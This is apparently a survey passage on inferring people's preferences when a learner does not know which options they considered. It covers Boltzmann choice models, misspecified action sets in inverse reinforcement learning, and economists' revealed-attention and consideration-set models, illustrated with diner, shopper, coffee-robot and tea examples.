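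In another experiment, observers expected him to follow his habit more when he was rushing than when he hesitated. A learner could use the same cues and give less weight to quick, familiar choices.

People don't always allow enough for others overlooking an option. Gershman and colleagues also showed 264 people a commuter's route home and then opened a shortcut. Of those who had seen him take the old route eight times, 86 per cent still predicted that he would switch at once. But the researchers cite work on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts.

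### Why lowering β doesn't fix the set

A learner that suspects it has the wrong set could keep every option in the set and lower β, so that each choice changes its beliefs less. This delays the mistaken inference but doesn't prevent it. In the peanut example, if the learner assumes that the shopper considers both packets, each flashy purchase adds β to the log odds that she likes packaging. With β at 0.1, one purchase raises the probability only from 50 to 52 per cent, but ten raise it to 73 per cent and fifty to 99 per cent.

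Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give an example in which the limit is physical. A person steers a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and even her best attempt to keep the cup upright spills three-quarters of it. The robot is undecided between two explanations, that she wants the cup upright and that she wants the coffee spilled. If it assumes she could have spilled any amount, from none to all, it will favour the second explanation for every β above zero.

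Lowering β also makes the learner worse at predicting what the shopper does. With β at 0.1, the learner would expect even someone who likes flashy packaging to buy the plain packet nearly half the time, and to buy the flashy one ten times in a row only about once in 600 tries. A shopper who never notices the plain packet buys the flashy one every time. If the learner estimated β from her purchases, it would raise β, because someone who never varies looks like someone who likes flashy packaging and makes no mistakes.

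Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the Boltzmann choice model helps explain this. The model is the most random of all the ways of choosing whose average reward comes within a certain distance of the best. A low β therefore means that a person falls well short of the best reward on average, with her errors scattered across all the options, whereas the shopper makes the same omission every time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* adds that someone who followed the model exactly would have to know the value of every action perfectly. The shopper, though, has no estimate of what the plain packet is worth.

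There is still evidence that a well-chosen β helps. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with various biases moving around grids of coloured squares. The learner first fitted β to their behaviour when the rewards were known, then used that β to infer unknown rewards. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Compared with setting β to 1, fitting it reduced regret when people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moments. It made no difference when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias.

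Ghosal and colleagues also found that guessing β too low does less harm than guessing it too high. When someone makes a poor choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises, but when she chooses perfectly, her true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. A learner that can't estimate the considered set is therefore safer with a low β.

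Fitting β to a known goal would not help the peanut learner, though. Suppose an experimenter asks the shopper to find the best value, and she never notices the plain packet. If the learner assumes she saw both, the β that fits best is zero. With β at zero, it would learn nothing from any of her choices, including one between two teas she had compared carefully.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people in small random decision problems and in a driving task. A learner using the standard model, which treats people as rational apart from random slips, sometimes ended up further from the truth than its prior. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. The learner infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

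However, Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough for the learner to do much better than with the standard model. They did not test missing options, but the peanut example gives a similar result. If the learner knows that the shopper either always or never considers the plain packet, but puts the chance that she considers it at 50 per cent instead of 20, then after ten purchases of the flashy packet it is 51 per cent confident that she likes packaging.

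## What happens when the assumed set is wrong, and which way to err

A learner that has to guess which options a person considered will often guess wrong. It can lean towards assuming that she considered many options, or only a few. Freedman and colleagues recommend assuming the larger set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the smaller one. Both groups support their advice with proofs and simulations, but they disagree about which mistake makes a learner overconfident.

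### Five kinds of wrong set

Suppose a diner considers only two dishes, one with half a spoonful of chilli and one with none, and orders the one with chilli. Each spoonful adds 1 to a dish's value if she likes chilli and subtracts 1 if she dislikes it. The learner initially assigns equal probability to these two possibilities and uses a Boltzmann choice model with β = 2. If it knows which two dishes she considered, it assigns a 73 per cent probability to her liking chilli, which in this example she does.

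Freedman and colleagues label each kind of wrong set with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across the true and assumed sets is one the person considered, and B if it is only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set only leaves out options she considered, 2 if it only adds options she didn't, and 3 if it does both. The table gives an example of each.

| Class | Error | Spoonfuls of chilli in the assumed set | Confidence that she likes chilli |
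|---|---|---|---|
| Correct set | None | 0 and 0.5 | 73% |
| A1 | Leaves out the plain dish | 0.5 | 50% |
| A2 | Adds a dish she would have liked less than her choice | 0, 0.4 and 0.5 | 69% |
| A3 | Leaves out the plain dish and adds one she would have liked less than her choice | 0.4 and 0.5 | 55% |
| B2 | Adds a dish she would have preferred | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 50% |
| B3 | Leaves out the plain dish and adds one she would have preferred | 0.5 and 1 | 27% |

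There is no class B1, because an assumed set that adds no options can't contain a better one. If the person takes an option outside the assumed set, the learner can detect that the set is wrong. Freedman and her co-authors suggest that it then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

A short formula explains most of the table. If the amounts in the assumed set are symmetric about a midpoint *m*, the odds that someone who chose the amount *x* likes chilli are

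$$\frac{P(\text{likes} \mid x)}{P(\text{dislikes} \mid x)} = e^{2\beta(x-m)}$$

The learner's conclusion therefore depends on whether her dish has more or less chilli than the middle of the assumed set. Adding hotter dishes raises the midpoint and makes her seem to be avoiding chilli. Leaving out the plain dish also raises it, so the set with both errors leads the learner to conclude that she probably dislikes chilli.

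### Lava and lost routes

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm by simulating a robot in four 20-by-20 grids. The robot starts in the upper-left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower right. Squares contain different amounts of lava. The true reward function adds 2 for reaching the goal and has one weight for lava and another for each step taken. The robot knows the value of the goal but has to infer the two weights from a person's demonstration.

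The researchers collected every route that was best under at least one candidate reward function, and randomly drew considered and assumed sets from those routes. They used six pairs of sets for each class in each grid. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her considered set, and the robot inferred her reward function using the assumed set.

Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that used the same inference method with the correct set. It can be negative, because inference from the correct set is still uncertain, and assuming the wrong set sometimes moves the robot's estimate closer to the truth.

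When the person had considered the best option, errors in the assumed set hardly mattered on average. Mean regret was 0.04 when the set left out options she had considered (A1), −0.04 when it included options she had not considered (A2), and −0.001 when it did both (A3). When she had not considered the best option, mean regret was 0.228 when the set only included extra options (B2) and 2.059 when it also left out options she had considered (B3).

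Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for the class's 24 runs. The differences among the other four classes are small compared with the spread within each, so they are weak evidence for preferring one kind of error to another.

### When errors cancel

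Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret can be zero. Let *R*(*X*, *c*) be the reward the robot earns after it observes choice *c* and infers what the person wants by assuming she considered set *X*. If she considered *X* and the robot assumed *Y*, the regret is *R*(*X*, *c*) − *R*(*Y*, *c*). If she considered *Y* and made the same choice, but the robot assumed *X*, the regret is *R*(*Y*, *c*) − *R*(*X*, *c*). When the two cases are equally likely, these regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero.

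If the diner considered only the dishes with 0 and 0.5 spoonfuls of chilli, but the learner assumed she also considered the one with 0.4, its confidence that she likes chilli would be 69 per cent instead of 73. If she considered all three and the learner left out the one with 0.4, its confidence would be 73 per cent instead of 69.

The proof requires that the person would choose the same option from the set she considered as from the learner's set. This holds whenever she considered the best option in the two sets combined. It fails when she never considered that option, because she would have chosen it from the learner's set. For example, a diner who likes chilli would have ordered the dish with a full spoonful if she had noticed it. So the theorem doesn't cover cases where people overlook their best option, which are what make restricted action sets interesting.

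The theorem also requires errors in both directions to be equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a learner that always assumes too many options or always too few.

### How a learner infers the opposite

In one simulated case, the person considered only two routes, both long and full of lava. She wanted to avoid lava and finish quickly, so she chose the route with slightly less lava. One robot assumed she had considered both of these routes and several better ones. It correctly inferred that she disliked lava. But some of the better routes were shorter than her choice and crossed just as much lava, so it wrongly inferred that she liked taking a long time.

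Another robot assumed a set that left out the route she had rejected. Without that route, her demonstration was the longest in the set and crossed the most lava. The robot therefore inferred that she wanted as much lava and as long a journey as possible, when she wanted the opposite of both.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets aren't realistic, so they also tested a more human error in a fifth grid. People tend to treat "goal" as meaning the end of the journey, so the simulated person considered only routes that finished there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because she didn't consider it, she demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot treated this as a deliberate choice. The regret from this single omission was 0.666.

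The researchers conclude that a learner should err towards assuming a large set of options. A large set is less likely to leave out options the person rejected, so her choice is less likely to look like the worst one available. If she did consider the best option, including options she didn't consider does little harm and may even help.

But the learner doesn't control whether the person considered her best feasible action. If the learner assumes she considered everything feasible, it is in class A2 when she did consider that action and in class B2 when she didn't. It will usually be in B2 with someone who overlooks most of what she could do, so the safest classes in the simulation are available mainly for people whose limits hardly matter.

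### The case for a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a user who spills most of a cup of coffee because she can't control the robot arm well enough. They argue that the robot should compare her demonstration only with alternatives it has good reason to think she could have produced, instead of with everything the arm could do.

The theory assumes that the person always takes the best option in her set. A reward function is therefore ruled out unless it makes her choice the best option in the assumed set. Adding options to the assumed set can rule out more reward functions but never fewer, and removing options has the opposite effect.

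If the assumed set contains everything she considered and more, the learner may rule out her true reward function and become certain of a false one. The learner never rules out her true reward function if the set contains only options she considered. In the worst case, the set contains only her choice, which is then the best option under every reward function, so the learner's beliefs don't change.

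A robot might hope to discover the person's set by waiting for her to demonstrate everything in it. Jonnavittula and Losey show why this would take too long. If a person has *n* options with rewards between 0 and 1 and follows the Boltzmann choice model, the chance that she demonstrates a given worst option at least once in *N* attempts is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-2+e^{\beta}}{n-1+e^{\beta}}\right)^{N}$$

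Suppose a user can tilt the cup or turn it over. With β at 5, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that she turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations, because she is trying to show the robot what she wants.

Their algorithm therefore generates the missing alternatives by varying each demonstration in three ways. Some variations are noisy copies, as if the user's hand had slipped. Others are the closest movements she could have made with less joystick input, and the rest are the closest movements with fewer changes of input. The robot then applies Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann choice model, treating the demonstrations and these variations as everything she could have done. If the simpler movements would have spilled more coffee than hers did, the robot can infer that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

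Jonnavittula and Losey tested this on simulated people with different values of β. One person steered around lava but could see only a small area. Others balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft but couldn't change their inputs quickly, and another guided three cars but could control only one at a time. Robots that assumed the person could do anything were more confident than a robot that knew the person's true set, while robots that used noisy or simpler alternatives were less confident. The full algorithm inferred what people wanted from their flawed demonstrations.

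Ten students then used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the arm's hand, stack a marker while the robot added random movements, and carry coffee when moving the arm also tilted the cup. They gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The algorithm estimated what the students wanted more accurately than either a robot that assumed they could do anything or one that used only noisy alternatives. It also had lower regret, which in this study means the reward lost compared with the best possible movement under the true reward function, and the students rated it higher.

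The experiment is a fair test of the coffee problem but not of the general advice. The researchers made all three tasks so hard that nobody could demonstrate the best option, so a robot that assumed people could was bound to do badly. They didn't test tasks that people could demonstrate well, where assuming a larger set might have taught the robot more. Ten students are also a small sample, and the method needs tuning for each environment.

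### Why they disagree about confidence

Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that too large a set makes a learner overconfident. But in experiments by Freedman and colleagues, sets that were too large tended to make the robot underconfident, and sets that were too small tended to make it overconfident. The simulated people in those experiments also chose perfectly, but the robot, unlike Jonnavittula and Losey's learner, allowed for mistakes.

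If the learner assumes perfect choice, an extra option can only rule out reward functions. With equal priors, ruling some out always makes it more certain. (With unequal priors it may not. If the learner gives three reward functions probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent and rules out the favourite, it is left with even odds between the other two.)

If β is finite, an extra option makes her choice less probable under every reward function, and its effect on the inference depends only on the relative sizes of these losses. When the diner considered the dishes with 0 and 0.5 spoonfuls, the learner should have been 73 per cent confident that she likes chilli. If it wrongly adds a dish with one spoonful, its confidence falls to 50 per cent, which is too low. If it instead adds a dish with two spoonfuls, its confidence falls to 15 per cent, so it is 85 per cent confident that she dislikes chilli,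 which is both wrong and overconfident.

As β rises, the learner's probability that she dislikes chilli approaches 100 per cent if the set includes the two-spoonful dish, but stays at 50 per cent if it includes the one-spoonful dish instead, because her choice is then exactly in the middle. A learner that assumed perfect choice would reject both explanations, since someone who likes chilli would have ordered the hotter dish and someone who dislikes it the plain one. If it also allowed for a diner who wants exactly half a spoonful, it would conclude with certainty that she is one. The robot that learns to spill three-quarters of the coffee makes this kind of error.

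A large set can make a choice less informative, even when the set is correct. Ghosal and colleagues give an example with a single unknown preference, where the learner always gets more information from asking someone to choose between two extreme options than from a free demonstration. This is because a demonstration also allows cautious choices in between, which fit either preference fairly well.

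Allowing for mistaken choices also weakens the guarantee that assuming a small set leads to no false conclusions. Suppose the diner actually considered dishes with 0, 0.5 and 2 spoonfuls of chilli and ordered the one with 0.5. A learner that assumes the correct set would assign a 15 per cent probability to her liking chilli, while one that leaves out the hottest dish would assign 73 per cent.

### What happens with more data

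If the learner's set omits the hottest dish, the resulting error disappears over many meals. A diner who dislikes chilli will order the plain dish more often than the one with half a spoonful, so the learner will still infer her dislike. Adding a dish she never considers causes an error that grows with each meal. Suppose she likes chilli and considers only the dishes with 0 and 0.5 spoonfuls, but the learner's set also includes one with two. Whichever of her two dishes she orders, the learner becomes more confident that she dislikes chilli.

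Economists have known for decades that, in the Boltzmann choice model, wrongly adding options to the assumed set generally leads to estimates that stay wrong however much data there is, while a learner can get correct estimates from only part of the true set. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain this in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*. It happens because, in this model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is in the set.

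Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, pointed out that the survey had stated the result too broadly. The estimates generally need a correction if the learner chooses the smaller set after seeing what the person did, and would have chosen a different set had the person picked another option in that set. Suppose a learner always compares a diner's order with the next milder dish. When she orders the plain dish, there is no milder dish to compare it with, so the learner gets no evidence. Any other order gives the learner evidence that she likes chilli. Given enough meals, the learner would become certain that she likes it, even if she hates chilli and occasionally orders it by mistake.

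Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and added the requirement that every sequence of purchases in the smaller set lead to the same set. If someone buys bar 1 and then bar 2, for example, the learner can compare this with buying them in the reverse order, but not with buying bar 1 twice. Their original method had worked about as well in the simulations despite the error.

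The same problem could affect the coffee robot, because it builds its alternatives around what the user did. It pools the alternatives from all her demonstrations, which helps if the demonstrations vary. But if she is clumsy and always overcorrects with the joystick, the simpler alternatives will contain less movement than her demonstrations, and the robot could infer that she wanted the extra movement.

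Real chocolate purchases show how much the assumed set can matter. Crawford and colleagues estimated how much a large increase in past advertising (one standard deviation) added to the value of a chocolate bar, when bars cost 58 pence on average. The estimate was 52.5 pence if they assumed that people considered every bar, and 25.9 pence if they assumed that people considered only bars they had bought in the previous year. Nobody knows the true figure, but advertising can make people notice a bar as well as want it. A learner that assumes people noticed every bar will mistake some of the noticing for wanting, as the robot did with the flashy peanuts.

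Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated 1,000 people whose true preferences were known. Each person considered 10 options out of 100, and the learner estimated how much they cared about one attribute relative to another. This ratio was off by 32 per cent when the learner assumed that people considered all 100 options. It was off by only 4.6 per cent, which was within the range of chance, when the learner used just the options each person had chosen on six occasions, even though these sets usually contained only two or three options. A robot may therefore not need to see everything a person considers, which would take a very long time.

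The small sets did have a drawback. With six choices per person, the learner estimated the weight on one attribute at 0.185 when it was really 0.5. It got the trade-offs between attributes about right but greatly underestimated how decisive people were.

This method also depends on conditions staying the same. When the options' attributes changed from one occasion to the next, the six-choice estimate was 13 per cent too low. The error faded only after about 40 past choices, by which time three-quarters of people had chosen everything they considered at least once. Travel times change daily, so this is a concern for a learner that observes commuters. Still, the 13 per cent error was less than half the error from assuming that people considered all 100 options.

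### How little error is enough

A wrong set is one of many ways a model of a person can be wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies such errors in general. For each reward function, let *f* give the policy the learner expects the person to follow, and let *g* give the policy she actually follows. If her true reward function is *R*, the learner observes *g*(*R*) and infers a reward function *R*′ for which *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*). The paper measures the error by how differently *R* and *R*′ rank policies, so the error is zero when the two rankings are the same.

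For the Boltzmann choice model, they prove that the error is always at most ε exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{with} \quad d(R, t(R)) \le \varepsilon$$

for every reward function *R*. Here *t* changes one reward function into another, and *d* is the distance between them. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone who wants almost the same things.

A person with a restricted action set usually doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If she never considers an action, no reward function reproduces her behaviour under the Boltzmann choice model, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If she considers it occasionally, some reward function fits, but it may be very different from her true one, as in the earlier example of an action taken 9.9 per cent of the time.

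In theory, much smaller errors can also matter. Skalse and Abate show that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the learner thinks the person's discount factor is 0.91, and considers a reward function that gives 910 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The learner calculates that these cancel, so the person's behaviour gives no evidence against this reward function. But if the real discount factor is 0.9, each visit is worth 10, and scaling up both numbers can make that value as large as one likes. A robot that acted on this reward function would keep entering the room for no reason.

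Slightly wrong beliefs about what each action leads to can do similar damage. Being wrong about β is harmless in this theory, because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so an error just rescales the reward function. That result applies to a learner that sees the person's entire policy. A wrong β can still mislead a learner that has seen only a few choices.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, including contrived ones like the room. A learner would do better if it could exclude the contrived ones, but it would have to be sure that the true function wasn't among them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But in its experiments with several biases and environments, the inferred reward consistently improved as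 the model came closer to how people behaved. Skalse and Abate object that the 2022 paper measures the distance between reward functions in a way that can make opposite preferences look close. Still, the experiments suggest that a better guess about the considered set is useful even if it isn't exact.

Later work has found guarantees for milder errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function close to her true one, for example because she is slightly mistaken about the goal. That assumption is reasonable for small misjudgements, but it doesn't fit someone who has never heard of an option she would love.

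### Choosing a side

Assuming a large set makes the learner less likely to leave out options the person considered and rejected. This matters most when her options were mediocre and she picked the least bad one, because a learner that leaves out the worse options can wrongly infer that she prefers bad results. A large set is reasonable when she probably did consider the best option, as when she chooses from a short menu on a screen or works at a job she has done for years.

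A small set helps keep the learner from mistaking options the person never considered for ones she rejected. It is the better choice when she has far more feasible actions than she could think about, and when acting on a false belief would be worse than learning slowly. But Jonnavittula and Losey prove their guarantee for sets that contain only options the person considered. A learner that aims for a small set and guesses badly may leave out options she rejected and include a better one she never considered, the combination that did the most damage in the lava grids. The learner should therefore add an option only if it has some evidence that she considered it, such as an earlier purchase or her own report.

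When a person overlooks most of her options, assuming the small set seems the better default. The error from assuming the large set is almost guaranteed in her case, and more data makes it worse.

A learner with enough data can also test whether its set is too large. Crawford and colleagues compared estimates from larger and smaller sets, reasoning that removing options people did consider shouldn't systematically change the estimates. When they replaced the full range of chocolates with each buyer's past purchases, estimated price sensitivity changed significantly for about two-thirds of buyers, which suggests that the full range was too large. When they shortened the purchase record from twelve months to eleven, the estimates for about two-thirds of buyers showed no detectable change.

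An analyst can also avoid choosing which way to err. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that each person considered at least some minimum number of options. If someone considers at least five dishes out of 100 and picks her favourite among them, the dish she orders can't be one of her four least favourite. This is true whichever five or more she considered, but the analyst learns very little about what she likes. To learn more, the analyst needs further assumptions or another source of evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses another source of evidence. Demonstrations alone can't show whether a person ignored something because she didn't care about it or because she wasn't paying attention, so the robot explains what it is unsure of and asks her for another demonstration.

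## What choices alone reveal about the considered set

The methods described so far start from a guess about what a person considered, or from evidence such as her past purchases. A learner can't work out the considered set from her choices alone without some assumption about what people notice. Whatever she picks may be the only option she thought of, in which case her choice is no evidence of what she prefers. Seeing her choose many times doesn't help. Someone who takes the bus on 70 per cent of mornings and the train on the rest may think only of the one she takes that day. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that an explanation of this kind is always available and fits any preference.

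### Why more behaviour doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this. They suppose that the learner already knows the person's whole policy π, so it can predict what she will do in any situation. It then has to explain the policy with a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and oversights. The explanation fits if

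$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*, because a planner can return π whatever *R* is. Someone who considers only the action she is about to take has a planner like this.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged, and a learner can resolve many of the other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. Watching longer doesn't separate what a person wants from which options she considers, because that ambiguity remains even when the learner knows everything she would do.

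If a robot acts without resolving the ambiguity, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the worst possible, whatever it does. Suppose it has to bring her tea or coffee, and each is worth somewhere between −1 and 1 to her. If it always brings tea, she could end up 2 worse off than with coffee. Tossing a coin cuts the worst expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

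When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible by this measure. She might want nothing and act as she does anyway, she might want exactly the action she takes at every moment, or she might always pick the action she hates most. Each of these needs only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it has to produce.

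The learner can't even use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. If the learner takes the correct explanation and reverses both the reward function and the planner's response to it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such reversals briefly, though someone could contrive a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account and its reverse are both among the simplest.

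They conclude that a learner needs assumptions it can't get from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Economists who study limited attention assume that a person picks the best of what she considers, which rules out someone who pursues what she hates but not someone who considers only one option. To rule out the second person, they need a further assumption about how the considered set changes when the menu, the list of available options, changes.

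### Taking an option away

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. If Γ(*S*) is the set she considers when the menu is *S*, then

$$\Gamma(S \setminus y) = \Gamma(S) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(S)$$

Suppose a person chooses *x* from a menu but switches to something else when *y* is no longer available. If she hadn't considered *y*, removing it would have left her considered set unchanged, and she would still have chosen *x*. She must therefore have considered *y* and preferred *x* to it.

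A learner can chain these inferences together. In an example adapted from the paper, a supermarket stocks four cereals in two aisles, and a customer visits only the first aisle, which has room for two cereals. When all four are in stock, the first aisle holds oats and granola, and she buys granola. When oats run out, muesli replaces them and she buys muesli. When granola runs out too, bran replaces it and she buys bran. Removing oats changed her choice from granola to muesli, so she prefers granola to oats. Removing granola changed her choice from muesli to bran, so she prefers muesli to granola, and therefore to oats.

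The learner can infer that she prefers muesli even though she never buys it when oats are in stock, because the shop never puts both in the first aisle. An economist who looked only at what she buys when both are in stock would conclude that she prefers oats. From her preference for muesli, the learner can also infer that she overlooks it whenever she buys oats with both in stock.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, without more assumptions, a learner can infer which of two options she prefers only if such a chain connects them. If no chain does, her choices are consistent with either ranking. Her choices can also refute the original assumption, which must be false if the chains form a circle.

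The assumption is plausible for someone who doesn't suspect she is missing anything, or for someone who looks only at the first page of search results. It also holds for a person who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting, as long as she learns nothing new from the menu itself. If she decided not to inspect an option, its removal gives her no reason to inspect others.

The test needs choices by the same person from menus that differ by one option, and it works only if she appears inconsistent. If her choices are perfectly consistent, the learner can infer nothing, because she may have compared every option or considered only the ones she chose. For example, the peanut shopper keeps buying the flashy packet when the cheap one sells out, just as she would if she had compared the two and preferred the flashy one.

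One way around this is to assume that she always considers at least two options. Her choices from pairs would then reveal her whole ranking, but the shopper who noticed only one packet violates that assumption. Another way is to use evidence other than her choices, such as eye tracking. If it shows that she looked at the cheap packet before buying the flashy one, the learner can infer that she prefers the flashy one. That preference may in turn reveal what she overlooked on other occasions.

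The assumption can also fail without the choices showing it. For example, a shopper might buy plum jam when the shelf holds plum, apricot and cherry, but never buy plum when there are only two jams. Between apricot and cherry, she buys cherry. Removing either apricot or cherry changes her choice from plum, so the test ranks plum above both. Masatlioglu and his co-authors suggest that a hard choice between apricot and cherry might make her search further, and that only then does she find the plum jam.

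But perhaps a crowded shelf makes jams harder to notice. Masatlioglu and his co-authors mention another model, in which a person who notices something on a full shelf also notices it on an emptier one. Under this model, she noticed plum among three jams, so she must also have noticed it in both pairs where she rejected it, which makes plum her least favourite. The same four choices therefore lead to opposite conclusions, each certain if its assumption is true. The learner needs other information to tell whether removing a jam makes her search less or notice more.

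### When attention varies by chance

The removal test supposes that a person always makes the same choice from the same menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, let attention vary. Theirs is the rule of independent consideration described earlier. If *g*(*a*) is the chance that a person considers option *a*, she takes *a* when she considers it and considers nothing better:

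$$p(a, A) = g(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} \big(1 - g(b)\big)$$

where *A* is the menu and *b* ≻ *a* means that she prefers *b* to *a*. If she considers nothing, she leaves without buying.

Suppose a customer prefers green tea to black, but considers green tea on only 30 per cent of her visits and black tea on 80 per cent. She buys green tea whenever she considers it, which is on 30 per cent of visits. She buys black tea when she considers it but not green, which is on 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of visits. Fitting the Boltzmann choice model to her purchases, with leaving as a third option, would suggest that she prefers black tea. The table shows what each model predicts when one of the teas sells out.

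| Teas in stock | Independent consideration | Boltzmann choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% green, 56% black | 30% green, 56% black |
| Only black | 80% black | 80% black |
| Only green | 30% green | 68% green |

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, an option loses sales only to options the customer likes better. Black tea's share of sales rises from 56 to 80 per cent when green tea sells out, so the customer prefers green. The ratio of 56 to 80 is 0.7, which is the chance that she doesn't consider green tea, so *g*(green) is 0.3. This one removal is enough if the learner already assumes the model is right. But the Boltzmann model also predicts 80 per cent, so telling the two models apart requires sales data from when black tea sells out. Green tea's share will stay at 30 per cent if the customer passes it over only because she doesn't consider it.

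Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies uniquely determine both the ranking and every consideration probability. Their general result requires frequencies from every possible menu of the options.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that she compares everything she considers. Suppose a customer looks at the green tea shelf first, notices the tea 30 per cent of the time, and takes it without looking further if she notices it. Otherwise she moves on to the black tea, which she notices 80 per cent of the time and then takes. Her choices match the table exactly, although she never compares the teas and may like black better. For any number of options, the formula gives the same numbers whether its ordering represents her preferences or the sequence in which she looks. If a person stops at the first acceptable idea, a learner could mistake the most accessible option for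 the favourite.

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, don't require options to come to mind independently. Their only assumption about attention is the one in Kashaev and Aguiar's test, that removing an option never makes a considered set without it less likely. If μ(*T* | *S*) is the chance that a person considers exactly the set *T* when the menu is *S*, then

$$\mu(T \mid S) \le \mu(T \mid S \setminus y) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin T$$

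Assume that removing an option never makes a considered set without that option less likely. This holds for independent consideration, the logit attention rule and people who switch between several fixed ways of searching. Now suppose a customer buys jasmine tea on 40 per cent of visits when the shop also has mint, but on only 30 per cent when the mint has sold out. When both are in stock, she can buy jasmine without considering mint on at most 30 per cent of visits, because those considered sets would be at least as likely if the mint were gone. On at least 10 per cent of visits, then, she considers both and buys jasmine, which means she prefers jasmine to mint.

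The learner can infer less under the weaker assumption. In the earlier example, neither tea sells better when the other is in stock, so the learner can't infer which one she prefers. This method tests every possible ranking against the data and keeps those that the choices don't contradict, which may be most of them.

Cattaneo and colleagues recommend the model for repeated choices by one person from a changing menu, such as supermarket purchases or visits to a shopping website. The data can also come from a group if everyone has the same preferences. The model's monotonicity assumption fails for the crowded jam shelf, because considering plum alone becomes less likely when another jam is gone. Further restrictions on attention can rule out more preference rankings. *Revealed Attentional Interference* adds another monotonicity condition, which rejects many incorrect rankings in simulations,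 even with limited data.

### Prices that draw attention

Outside a laboratory, options seldom disappear one at a time, but their prices change constantly. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses these price changes to detect when people don't consider every option. In a standard choice model where everyone considers every option and a dollar matters equally whichever one they buy, raising the price of A by a dollar increases sales of B by exactly as much as raising the price of B by a dollar increases sales of A. If the two effects differ, and the model is otherwise right, some people aren't considering every option.

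Their simplest version describes people who already have a product, such as an insurance plan. Each person either keeps her default plan without looking at the others or wakes up and compares all of them. The chance of waking, μ, depends on the price of the default, *p*₀. Write *s*₀ for the share of people who end up with the default and *s_j* for the share who choose rival *j*. A higher default price makes the rival more attractive to those who are awake, and it also wakes more people. A higher price for the rival affects only those who are awake. Subtracting one effect from the other removes the part due to preferences and leaves

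$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

Suppose that 20 per cent of people are awake and half of them choose the only rival to the default plan, so the rival has a 10 per cent share. If the rival's price rises by $10, 0.4 per cent of people go back to the default. If the default's price rises by $10 instead, 0.4 per cent move to the rival because of the price. Another 2 per cent wake up and half of them also move, so the rival gains 1.4 points. The 1-point difference between the two responses is a tenth of the rival's share, and the share of people awake also grows by a tenth, from 20 to 22 per cent.

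The learner sees only the sales figures, which would fit an increase in attention from 40 to 44 per cent equally well. To find the level of attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would consider the other options if the default became expensive enough. If attention also follows a logistic curve as the default's price rises, data at two default prices are enough.

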